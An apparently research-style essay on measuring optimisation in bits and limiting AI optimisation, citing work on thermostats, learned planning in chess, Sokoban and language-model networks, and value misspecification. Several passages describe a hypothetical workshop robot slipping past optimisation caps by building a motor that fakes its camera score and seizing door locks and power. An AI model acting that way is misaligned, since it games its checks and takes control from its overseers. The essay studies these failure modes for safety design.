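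Limiting bits per hour wouldn't separate the thermostat from an agent with a 20-bit plan either. A limit of 5 bits an hour would let the thermostat run for ever, but the agent could also stay within it by spreading its plan over a day, which would use less than one bit an hour.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the word "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on how good each one is and then output a single choice. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly changes a candidate solution and checks the result. Only the final output matters, so a bad candidate along the way does no harm beyond using computing time.

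A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, makes a single flight with only partial feedback from its sensors, and every turn affects where it can go next. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the same distinction, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport a person to any point in space and back. Someone with this device could find the target by visiting places until they came across it.

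This affects how we count bits. In a selection process, the options and their scores are available, so we can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. For a controller, we have to assume what else might have happened, and often also what its target is. For example, we assumed that the temperature of the uncontrolled room could vary over a 20-degree range.

Demski arranges examples by how much they resemble agents. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or moving parts. Thermostats have a feedback loop, and most store a target temperature. Plants work like very complicated thermostats, but no single part of a plant represents the target. Guided missiles may also contain a simple model of the world, which they probably use with fixed formulas instead of a search. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching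 through thousands of possible continuations. Demski thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program. He also thinks one could perhaps invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostat-like devices a high one.

The post responded to a narrower definition from work on search inside trained networks. Under that definition, a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Plants don't qualify, although they achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings.

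Demski tries several ways to make the distinction exact, but none quite works. Selection might mean having perfect feedback about each option, but a thermostat with a perfect sensor would still be a controller. It might mean that trying one option doesn't affect the others. But a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines with fixed odds (a multi-armed bandit problem) still seems to be doing control, because every bad choice loses money. The most promising idea is that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But Demski considers natural selection a selection process, even though it works on living populations and has no final output. One reader argued that it belongs under control for these reasons. The post ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that a chess program is best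 analysed in both.

Another reader, who works on control systems, objected to the suggestion that control is what remains when trying out options becomes impractical. The owner of a cold hot tub could test thousands of on-and-off heating schedules, but none would beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. In this reader's view, we search when we don't know how our actions affect the result, and once we know, we can calculate what to do. Demski replied that search often works best when the rules are completely known, as in chess. Both points seem right to me, but about different problems. Together they mean that the amount of search a system does is a poor guide to how effectively it steers.

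### What a thermostat has to measure

A thermostat gets its advantage over a timer from its sensor, and there is a theorem about how large that advantage can be. In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), success means reducing the entropy of a system, which is how unpredictable its state is. The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction with feedback, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, or how many bits the controller's state reveals about the system. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

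Their simplest example works like a lamp with a single button that toggles it on and off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that can't see the lamp can't change those odds, whether or not it presses the button. A controller that can see it presses the button only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off, and one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy. If the lamp had a separate off button, the controller could press that without looking.

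The proof is short. If X′ is the state after the controller has acted, then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X′|C) = [H(X) − H(X|C)] + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)]

The inequality holds because knowing C can't increase the average uncertainty about X′. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information. The rest of the expression is the entropy that the action removes once a reading has narrowed down the initial state. For any given reading, the controller applies one fixed action to the remaining states, as a blind controller could. The entropy removed by the action therefore can't exceed ΔH_open, provided that ΔH_open is defined as the most entropy a blind controller can remove across all initial distributions.

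Suppose the air conditioner in our room can raise or lower the temperature by a chosen number of degrees in one step. Without a temperature reading, the controller can only shift the whole 20-degree range up or down. To bring the room into one particular one-degree band from any starting temperature, it has to measure which of the 20 bands the room is in, which takes 4.3 bits of information.

A thermostat that has been running for a while needs much less information per reading, because the room is already near 20 °C and the thermostat only has to correct changes since the last reading. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a similar case, a chaotic system in which small differences grow at every step. If the range of possible states doubles at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Their theorem covers a single control action, but *Open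 Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback.

As *Proof Explained* notes, the theorem also implies that a system must have information about its surroundings if it reduces entropy more than any blind policy could. This makes the theorem, on that account, a small step towards showing that successful optimisers model the world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) attempts a related result without probability distributions. It supposes that a regulator succeeds in making a measured outcome simple to describe, and examines how much shorter a description of the world must then become when we know the regulator's program.

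We can't use this to cap an agent's steering by limiting its sensors, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome the agent gets. A faulty thermostat that holds the room at exactly 29 °C reduces entropy as much as one that holds it at 20 °C. The blind baseline can also be very high. If the air conditioner can heat at full power until the room reaches 30 °C from any starting point, a blind controller can remove all 4.3 bits, and the theorem no longer requires a good thermostat to measure anything. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

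### One bit that unlocks many

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, which sounds like almost the same question. He initially guessed that observing n bits allows at most n more bits of optimisation. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reports that the answer was "arbitrarily many".

In the counterexample, a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. If the sender enters the right password, the message goes through, and otherwise the output is zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who has observed the password gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation increase the amount transmitted by nearly a million bits.

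A variant needs only one observed bit. The sender chooses a 1,000-bit number, which goes through only if it is odd or even as a hidden bit specifies. If the sender can't see the hidden bit, half the messages fail and about 500 bits get through on average. If the sender can see it, 999 bits get through.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because Wentworth's measure depends on how many different outcomes the agent can choose between, while entropy reduction depends on how predictable the outcome is. Wentworth imagines giving the agent a random goal and asks how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. An agent that can reliably produce any one of eight outcomes scores 3 bits.

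Suppose the sender has just one message to deliver. The output is always that message with the password and almost always zero without it. Since the output is almost perfectly predictable either way, knowing the password hardly changes the entropy. But it increases the number of outcomes the sender can choose between from practically one to 2 to the power of a million. The two measures happen to agree for the lamp.

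To explain this leverage, dr s examines what else the agent needs. A password is useful only if somebody has built a lock and the agent knows how it works. In a simple model world made of bits, dr s finds that a full list of the relevant rules takes up more bits than the optimisation it makes possible, but this is not a hard limit because regular rules can be compressed. Restricting what an AI system can observe is therefore weak protection in a world that already contains bank accounts, control rooms and other things that respond to short codes.

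### What to charge for a thermostat

Arbital raises the thermostat as a problem for mild optimisation. If installing one doesn't count as additional optimisation pressure, an agent may be able to add a lot of optimisation without building a complete second agent or rewriting itself.

The workshop example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the robot builds a small motor that slides the pink film further across the lens whenever the camera score is below 1.00. The motor is a thermostat for the score. It contains no plan and compares no options, yet it produces the same result as the maximiser, a perfect score and an unpainted car. The robot could also build controllers for the electricity supply, the door locks and the delivery of paint, which together would give it firm control of the workshop.

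But if controllers do count towards the limit, the 4,322 bits become a problem. A robot limited to a few dozen bits couldn't keep its paint warm for a day. If we raised the limit enough to allow thermostats, it would also allow almost any 20-bit plan.

Arbital describes one condition that would avoid some of this. The agent would think only with fixed, known algorithms that never maximise, and would build nothing that computes more than a pocket calculator. A simple thermostat is well within that limit. But a thermostat is essentially a switch that responds to a measurement, and a computer is many switches that respond to each other, so the condition would have to cover collections of devices as well as single ones. It would also rule out a lot of useful work.

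### Counting only search

One possible solution is to adopt the narrower definition that Demski was responding to and count only search against the budget. Bottle caps, valleys and thermostats would then use none of it, no matter how long they operate.

A contributor to that definition gave a reason for focusing on search. In an unfamiliar situation, a system that searches will still pick something that scores high on its objective, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. The contributor had little confidence in this argument and would have preferred a definition based on behaviour, because the damage comes from behaviour, but the group hadn't been able to find one.

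This rule counts no optimisation for the film motor, which is a serious flaw. We could try to count the search that went into designing it, but the robot could then build 10,000 copies without adding to the count. The robot might also need no search at all. To find the lowest point of a smooth bowl-shaped curve, a program can search by trying many points, or it can get the same answer without searching by using algebra to work out where the slope is zero. An agent that replaced its searches with formulas would look milder while it pursued its objective just as hard.

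The rule also penalises harmless search, such as a satnav comparing thousands of possible routes to the airport.

### Counting only what raises the score

Another option is to ignore the temperature and count bits only on the score the agent is trying to raise, which in the workshop is the camera score. Suppose that half of all jobs would pass inspection in a cold workshop and all of them pass in a warm one. The thermostat then adds one bit per job, even if keeping the workshop warm took thousands of correct temperature readings. But the film motor pushes the score to 1.00 and so exceeds a cap of 5 bits, as the film did.

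This works better than counting search, and it doesn't require a separate account for each device. Filan's liver example shows how such accounts go wrong. A pink car requires both the painters' livers and the national power grid, but if the baseline is a workshop where these already exist and only the agent is missing, they aren't attributed to the agent.

The remaining problem is steering that hardly affects the score. Suppose the robot already has a 0.999 probability of a passing job and wants 0.9999. It installs controllers on the doors so that nobody can interrupt the painting, and on the local power supply so that the camera never loses electricity. The job passes, as it almost certainly would have anyway, and it counts for the same number of bits as before. Taking over the building's doors and power adds nothing to the count, so counting bits on the score doesn't stop the familiar maximiser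 that seeks one more decimal place of certainty.

### Limiting the agent's choices

The last option is to stop classifying devices and instead limit how far the agent's own behaviour departs from the base distribution. For example, we might require that no course of action becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was among the human painters. If they installed a heater with a thermostat in one job out of 50, the robot may do so every time. How long the thermostat runs doesn't matter, because the limit applies to the decision to install it, not to each temperature reading. If the painters interfered with the building's power supply in one job out of 10 million, the robot may do so in at most one out of 100,000.

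I find this the most promising of the three approaches, because we can use it without deciding whether a thermostat is an optimiser. A controller is acceptable if the people we are copying would have built it about as often as the AI does. Assuming that painters practically never build a film motor, it isn't acceptable, and neither are the controllers on the doors.

The limit applies to choices, not to their consequences, so it depends on ordinary actions having ordinary effects. Entering a password is an ordinary action, but the password may give access to almost anything. A common action might also switch on a powerful system that someone else built. If one painter in 50 would have pressed that button without knowing what it did, the robot may press it too.

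The limit also has to apply to a complete course of action, rather than to each step separately. If the robot could at most double the probability of each step, it could still make a 30-step sequence about a billion times as probable as it was among the painters.

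## A planner made of many small choices

The problem of compounding small steps also arises inside the agent, because a capable AI system makes many small choices before it acts.

Suppose the workshop robot has to respray a car with a dented door. It chooses a past job to use as a model, a first subgoal, such as sanding the door or ordering filler, and which of several half-finished plans to work out further. Each time, it has a few candidates with rough scores. A programmer can write the choice as "take the candidate with the highest score" or as "take one of the better candidates at random". Arbital points out that at all sorts of steps in cognition, the highest-score version is just as easy to add as the random version. It may even be easier, because the random version also needs a rule for which candidates are good enough.

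Language models, a familiar example, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model can either draw a token at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one, and a single setting switches between the two.

### Thirty choices among four

Suppose a plan consists of 30 choices with four candidates each, and without optimisation all four are equally likely. There are 4³⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible plans, or roughly a billion billion. If the robot takes the top-ranked candidate every time, it can produce only one of them. Each choice contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 30 choices contribute 60 bits.

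To make this planner milder, we could have it choose at random between the two best candidates at each step. About a billion plans would remain possible, but they make up only one part in 2³⁰ of all the plans, so each would be about a billion times as probable as before.

| Rule at each of the 30 steps | Bits per step | Total bits | Share of plans still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the four | 2 | 60 | 1 in 2⁶⁰ |
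| Pick at random from the best two | 1 | 30 | 1 in 2³⁰, about a billion |
| Pick at random from the best three | 0.4 | 12.5 | 1 in about 5,600 |

Even the last rule, which only avoids the worst candidate, goes over a cap of 10 bits. To stay under that cap for 30 steps, the robot can use a third of a bit per step, which lets it reject about the worst fifth of the candidates. With 1,000 steps, it could reject only the worst 0.7%. The designer would therefore have to know the number of steps in advance, and a robot that took more steps would have to reject a smaller share of the candidates at each one.

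When an agent can correct its course, making each step milder may not make the result any milder. Suppose the friend driving to the airport never looks for the best road, but at each junction picks at random among the roads that lead closer to the airport. No step maximises anything and nobody can predict his route, but as long as every junction has such a road, he always arrives. With a million equally likely endpoints, he scores the full 20 bits, the same as a driver who worked out the shortest route, because the score depends only on the endpoint and the randomness affects only the route.

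### When the bits don't add up

The 60 bits measure how many plans the choices exclude, but excluding plans isn't always optimisation. Sixty coin tosses also produce one sequence out of 2⁶⁰, without anything steering them towards a particular result.

Suppose the robot picks the most recent memory, the subgoal that requires the least walking and the branch that is quickest to evaluate. If these criteria are unrelated to the camera score, the robot still selects one plan out of 2⁶⁰, but on average that plan will score no higher than a random one. Measured on the camera score, the robot's choices then provide only as many bits of optimisation as a random plan would get by luck, rather than 60.

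The two counts can differ even when every step serves the same goal. Suppose the four candidates at each step are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and a plan's quality is its total points. A planner that always takes the best candidate gets 90 points, which only one plan achieves, so it scores all 60 bits. A planner that picks at random from the better two gets 75 points on average. Roughly one random plan in four million does at least that well, which gives 22 bits, compared with 30 from adding up the steps. The count is lower because many plans this planner would never choose, with a few poor steps among mostly excellent ones, are just as good.

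Steps can also overlap. If one step rejects the half of the plans that use the most paint, and a later step rejects the half that cost the most, the second may remove almost nothing that the first left in. As with the thermostat's hourly readings, we have to take each step's probability given the steps before it:

total bits = Σ −log₂ P(a plan passes step k, given that it passed all earlier steps)

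Thirty steps add up to 30 bits only if each excludes half of the plans that passed the earlier steps, with plans weighted by the base distribution P. If all thirty steps apply the same one-bit test, the total is one bit. The total can also exceed the sum of the bits each step would give alone, if the tests conflict. For example, few plans may pass both a test that favours thick paint and one that favours fast drying.

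A designer therefore has to know how the steps' criteria relate to one another and to the outcome, because adding up the steps isn't enough to find the total. Criteria unrelated to the goal can also be unsafe. If being recent, close by and quick to evaluate all happen to correlate with skipping safety checks, the robot will skip the checks quite reliably, even though no step aims at that.

### Search against an explicit objective

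Under the proposal to count only search, we would ignore the small choices and look for a single process that compares whole plans. This proposal follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) in defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally against an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system is an optimiser then depends on the algorithm it runs, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

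On this definition, Filan's bottle cap is a product of optimisation but isn't an optimiser. The same is true of most neural networks that classify images. Their training process is an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that make few errors.

Training might also produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. They compare training to evolution, which selected organisms for leaving descendants and so produced human brains that pursue goals of their own. This matters for mildness because a mesa-optimiser could search hard and take extreme actions even if the system's designers never intended it to search.

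The 30-step planner shows how much this definition can miss. No part of it compares complete plans or represents how good a finished plan is. Each step compares four candidates using a local score. Yet in the example with points, taking the best of four at each step produces the same plan as a search through all 2⁶⁰ plans. We could say that the planner contains 30 tiny optimisers, but then almost any program that sorts lists would contain them too.

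The definition also leaves out systems that steer by fixed formulas, such as the guided missile, and limiting the computing power available for search would not affect them. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but concede in a footnote that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

In 2019, they had no clear example of a network that had learned to search for plans in this way. Researchers have since examined the internal workings of several networks.

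### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network suggests moves, and the program works through the continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Even so, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

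They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because these are most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates.

The network stores a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network relies on the numbers stored for that square, the correct move becomes less probable. Overwriting the square where the player's second move will land, in one of the middle layers, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the square where the first move lands and the altered square, the most important of the other 61 had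 less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first, using a table with one weight for each pair of squares. The network has about 1.5 million such weights. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal numbers, to predict where the second move would land. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

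The evidence that the network looks ahead is therefore strong, at least in difficult tactical positions. But search requires comparing alternative lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test for that. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot with the position.

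The network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but then fell behind another move, usually a quieter one. These "forgotten" puzzles showed much the same signs of look-ahead as the solved ones. In a general sample, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal state away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

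The network also estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. This is hard to reconcile with a single objective for the whole network. It seems to have learned a way of finding wins and a general preference for safe moves, and when the two conflict it sometimes plays the safe move. This can look like mildness, but nobody designed the preference to limit optimisation, and in most cases its effect disappeared when the experimenters intervened.

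### A Sokoban plan built square by square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns the game well from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure, only several rounds of internal computation before each move. It solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute at the start. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study which found that the network often pauses before acting, and that its internal plan changes faster during these pauses.

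Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three requirements for calling this planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained probes to read from the network which way the agent would next push a box off each square. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

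Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent acts on them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Then they changed the network's internal numbers so that the arrows followed the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the arrows first follow a blocked route and then switch to an open one.

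Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each of them laid out like the board. In 59 of these grids, a high number on a square means roughly "from here, move this way". Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network builds a plan as follows:

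1. It marks short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Small filters, each covering a few squares, extend every piece by a square or so at a time, and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

This is a planner made of many small choices. The fourth step comes close to taking the highest-scoring option, which is the kind of step Arbital was referring to. Nobody programmed this mechanism, and it also appeared in four other networks trained separately. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

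They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a learned value stored for each direction on each square. That seems fair if "search" can include a process in which paths grow and compete. But the stored values don't include everything the agent pursues. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every move, while the stored values include no penalty for length. The agent still prefers shorter routes, because a path with less distance to cover usually connects first and then wins the competition. The experimenters exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Anyone who took the stored values for the agent's objective would have missed its preference for shorter routes, which comes from the timing of the steps.

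The number of steps isn't fixed either. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened its path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4. A per-step limit strict enough for plans on the small board would be too loose for the longer plans on the large one.

### Rhymes in language models

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment on rhyme, the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found internal components that stood for the word "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these components, the line often ended in "habit" and the words leading up to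 the rhyme changed too. When they inserted "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme. This account comes from *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model and that outsiders can't reproduce it.

Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for lines with two different rhymes, then added it to the model's internal state at one position near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", for example, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without this change, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards "-ight". They conclude that all language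 models with at least a billion parameters plan in this way.

Two later studies are more cautious. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes the planned word and also shapes the preceding words so that the planned word fits. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", for example, a model must first choose "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Switching off its internal components for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an". The evidence for planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could push the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

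In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the internal state there with one from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in 63% of cases at the best layer. The swap had little effect on the other models, because they used the last word of the first line instead.

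This explains part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues applied their push either at the line break or at the last word, whichever worked better. A push at the last word would also change the rhyme in a model that makes no plan and only looks back. But they also found that the models still supplied the right rhyme more often than chance when the first line and the final word of the second were removed, so the rest of the second line must have led up to the rhyme to some extent.

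None of these experiments shows that a language model has a single goal behind all its planning. "Rabbit" is a target for one line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, which they describe as "piecemeal planning abilities". But they don't rule out a unified goal in larger models. Planning increased with size in their experiments, and all the models in these studies are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may push models harder towards planning, because a model is then trained on the consequences of its own bad choices.

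### Arbital's condition on each step

Under Arbital's condition, mentioned earlier in the discussion of thermostats, an agent may think only in local steps, using fixed, known algorithms that never maximise, and may build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. The limit on complexity also applies to conditional steps in the agent's own policy.

An agent that meets this condition may not be mild, as the arithmetic above shows. A planner that picks at random from the better two candidates meets the condition and still excludes all but a billionth of the plans. A robot driver that takes any road leading closer to the airport also meets it, and always arrives. The condition needs a further limit on how the steps combine. That limit could include the number of steps, but it must also take the result into account, as the driver example shows.

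It would be hard to make trained networks meet the condition anyway. Their weights can stay fixed after training, but "definitely don't maximise" is harder to satisfy, because training keeps whatever lowers the error or raises the reward. The Sokoban network, for example, learned a winner-takes-all step that nobody had specified. Language models contain similar steps. Components called attention heads select which earlier words the model draws on, which is roughly the choice of which memory to retrieve. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found a head that, at the line break, gives about 99% of its weight to the word that sets the rhyme. This is very close to always taking the top candidate, and it is harmless, so a ban on maximising steps would forbid many that nobody objects to.

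A developer could instead add randomness to the network's output, but that would not change the internal choices. By the time the Sokoban agent selects a move, competition between paths may already have determined the route.

"Known" is the hardest requirement to meet. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 grids in their network and couldn't interpret 21 of them. The network is small and plays only one puzzle game, and they believe nobody has described a network of comparable complexity in more detail.

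Checking for forbidden steps is also difficult, because a guarantee requires showing that there are none. Probes would raise false alarms, since they found the rhyme at the line break even in models that made no use of it there. Interventions do show whether a network uses something, but they can miss a mechanism that is spread over several components. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, they measured no effect. Replacing the three most likely heads together did almost nothing, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered, and a large model has far too many combinations to test them all. Such experiments also cover only the inputs tested.

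A designer who writes the planner by hand is in a better position. She knows how many steps it has and how each one chooses, so she can calculate or simulate their combined effect. But each step needs scores for its candidates, and for a task as varied as running a workshop, those scores would probably come from a trained network.

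## A railway agent with one wrong value

A trained network's scores will sometimes be wrong, and one wrong score can spoil the whole result if the optimiser is strong enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls a switch for each that either sends the train straight on or makes it turn. People want both trains to go straight on, because an unnecessary turn slows a train down. If both trains turn, they crash.

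| Switch setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent has the right value for three of the four settings. A maximiser with these values would still cause a crash every time, because it rates the crash highest.

### Raising the pressure at the junction

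To see what a weaker optimiser would do, we need a definition that allows for degrees. Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule that takes a value function g, a starting distribution p over the possible states of the world and a number k, and returns a new distribution. The rule has to meet four conditions:

1. When k is 0, the distribution stays as it was.
2. Raising k never lowers the expected value of g.
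3. As k grows without limit, the probability of a state with nearly the highest possible g approaches 1.
4. The expected value of g also approaches the highest possible value.

If values are bounded, as they are here, the last two conditions are equivalent. Without an upper bound they can differ, because an optimiser could keep raising the expected value by giving a tiny probability to better and better states while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones. The third condition excludes this.

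Cross and colleagues call k the optimising power, but it is a pressure, like λ in the workshop. Their main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, uses the same formula as the workshop robot. The new probability of a state x is p(x) × e^(k × g(x)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that without the agent, each of the three safe settings has a probability of 0.33 and the crash has a probability of 0.01 (these numbers are invented). At k = 10, the formula multiplies the probability of going straight on, the best setting, by e⁹ and that of the crash by e¹⁰, before rescaling. This raises the probability of the crash relative to going straight on by a factor of about 2.7, but the crash started out 33 times less likely, so it is still about 12 times less likely. At k = 50 the factor is about 148, and the crash becomes more likely than going straight on.

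| k | Average value to the agent | Average value to people | Probability of a crash | Average value to people if all four settings start out equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 3% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 7% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 18% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 82% | 0.01 |

At first the agent mostly moves probability away from the two settings in which one train turns, which it values correctly. By k = 10, the probability of the worse one has fallen from 33% to about 0.5%, so reducing it further gains little. From then on, the agent mainly moves probability from straight journeys to crashes. The average value to people peaks at about 0.82 near k = 9 and is back where it started by k = 25.

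Even at the peak, k = 9, the probability of a crash is 6%, six times what it was without the agent. The average is better only because both trains now go straight on 80% of the time. A railway would presumably want a limit on how much more likely the agent can make any one setting, which a quantilizer provides.

### Why the starting point matters

The last column of the table never rises. To see why, we can differentiate the average value to people, E[f], with respect to k. For the Boltzmann optimiser this gives

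rate of change of E[f] = E[f × g] − E[f] × E[g]

where all the averages use the probabilities at the current k. The right-hand side is the covariance of f and g. It is positive if the settings that the agent rates above its average tend to be those that people rate above theirs.

With a 1% chance of a crash at the start, the covariance is about +0.04, so a little pressure helps. With four equally likely settings, it is −0.01, and even the gentlest pressure does harm. The agent's values are the same in both cases, and only the base distribution differs. The break-even crash probability is 19%, if the other settings share the rest equally. Mild optimisation therefore helps only if the agent's values and ours agree on average over what would happen without the agent.

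As the pressure rises, the average shifts towards states that the agent rates highly, where the agreement may be worse. Maier and colleagues describe this statistically by keeping only the top fraction of options by proxy score, then shrinking that fraction further and further. If very large errors in the proxy are common enough compared with very large true values, the correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction falls to zero, and further optimisation becomes useless. If large errors are more common still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. The junction resembles the second case, because the agent's only error is a large one at the top of its ranking.

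The effect of a given k also depends on the form of the optimiser. Cross and colleagues point out that a rule that jumps straight to the best state whenever k is above 0 also meets their conditions. With that rule, the trains crash even at k = 0.001. We therefore can't rely on a limit such as "k may not exceed 10" unless we know how k changes the probabilities.

### Tests that a catastrophic agent can pass

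Could the designers have caught the wrong value before putting the agent in charge? Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who can't make an agent's values identical to people's, but can guarantee that the two are similar in some specified way. If the agent's values are similar in that way, the researchers let it optimise the world.

Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation pushes the expected value to people to the lowest possible level. This must happen for every optimiser and for every starting distribution that gives all states a nonzero probability. A milder version of the definition only requires the expected value to end up at or below some level η (eta).

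Their first test applies to a world with a finite number of states, N, and guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of those states. If people rate every state below 1, the perfect score, an agent with catastrophic values can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N. The proof copies the human values and changes the worst one to 1, as the table for the junction did. The junction has four settings, so β must be below 1/4 to exclude such an agent. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and the test can exclude every catastrophic agent only by rejecting any error at all, including harmless ones.

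The result is less severe if people rate m of the states as perfect and use at least three different values overall. Catastrophic values can then pass only if β is at least (m + 1)/N, because the agent has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one.

But this is partly a result of the strict definition. Suppose going straight on is worth 1.0 to both people and the agent, and the agent still values the crash at 1.0. Some optimisers will then settle on the straight journey and others on the crash, so the agent's values don't count as catastrophic. A Boltzmann optimiser with our starting probabilities would still have a 3% chance of a crash, so a test that excludes every catastrophic agent can pass one that sometimes crashes trains.

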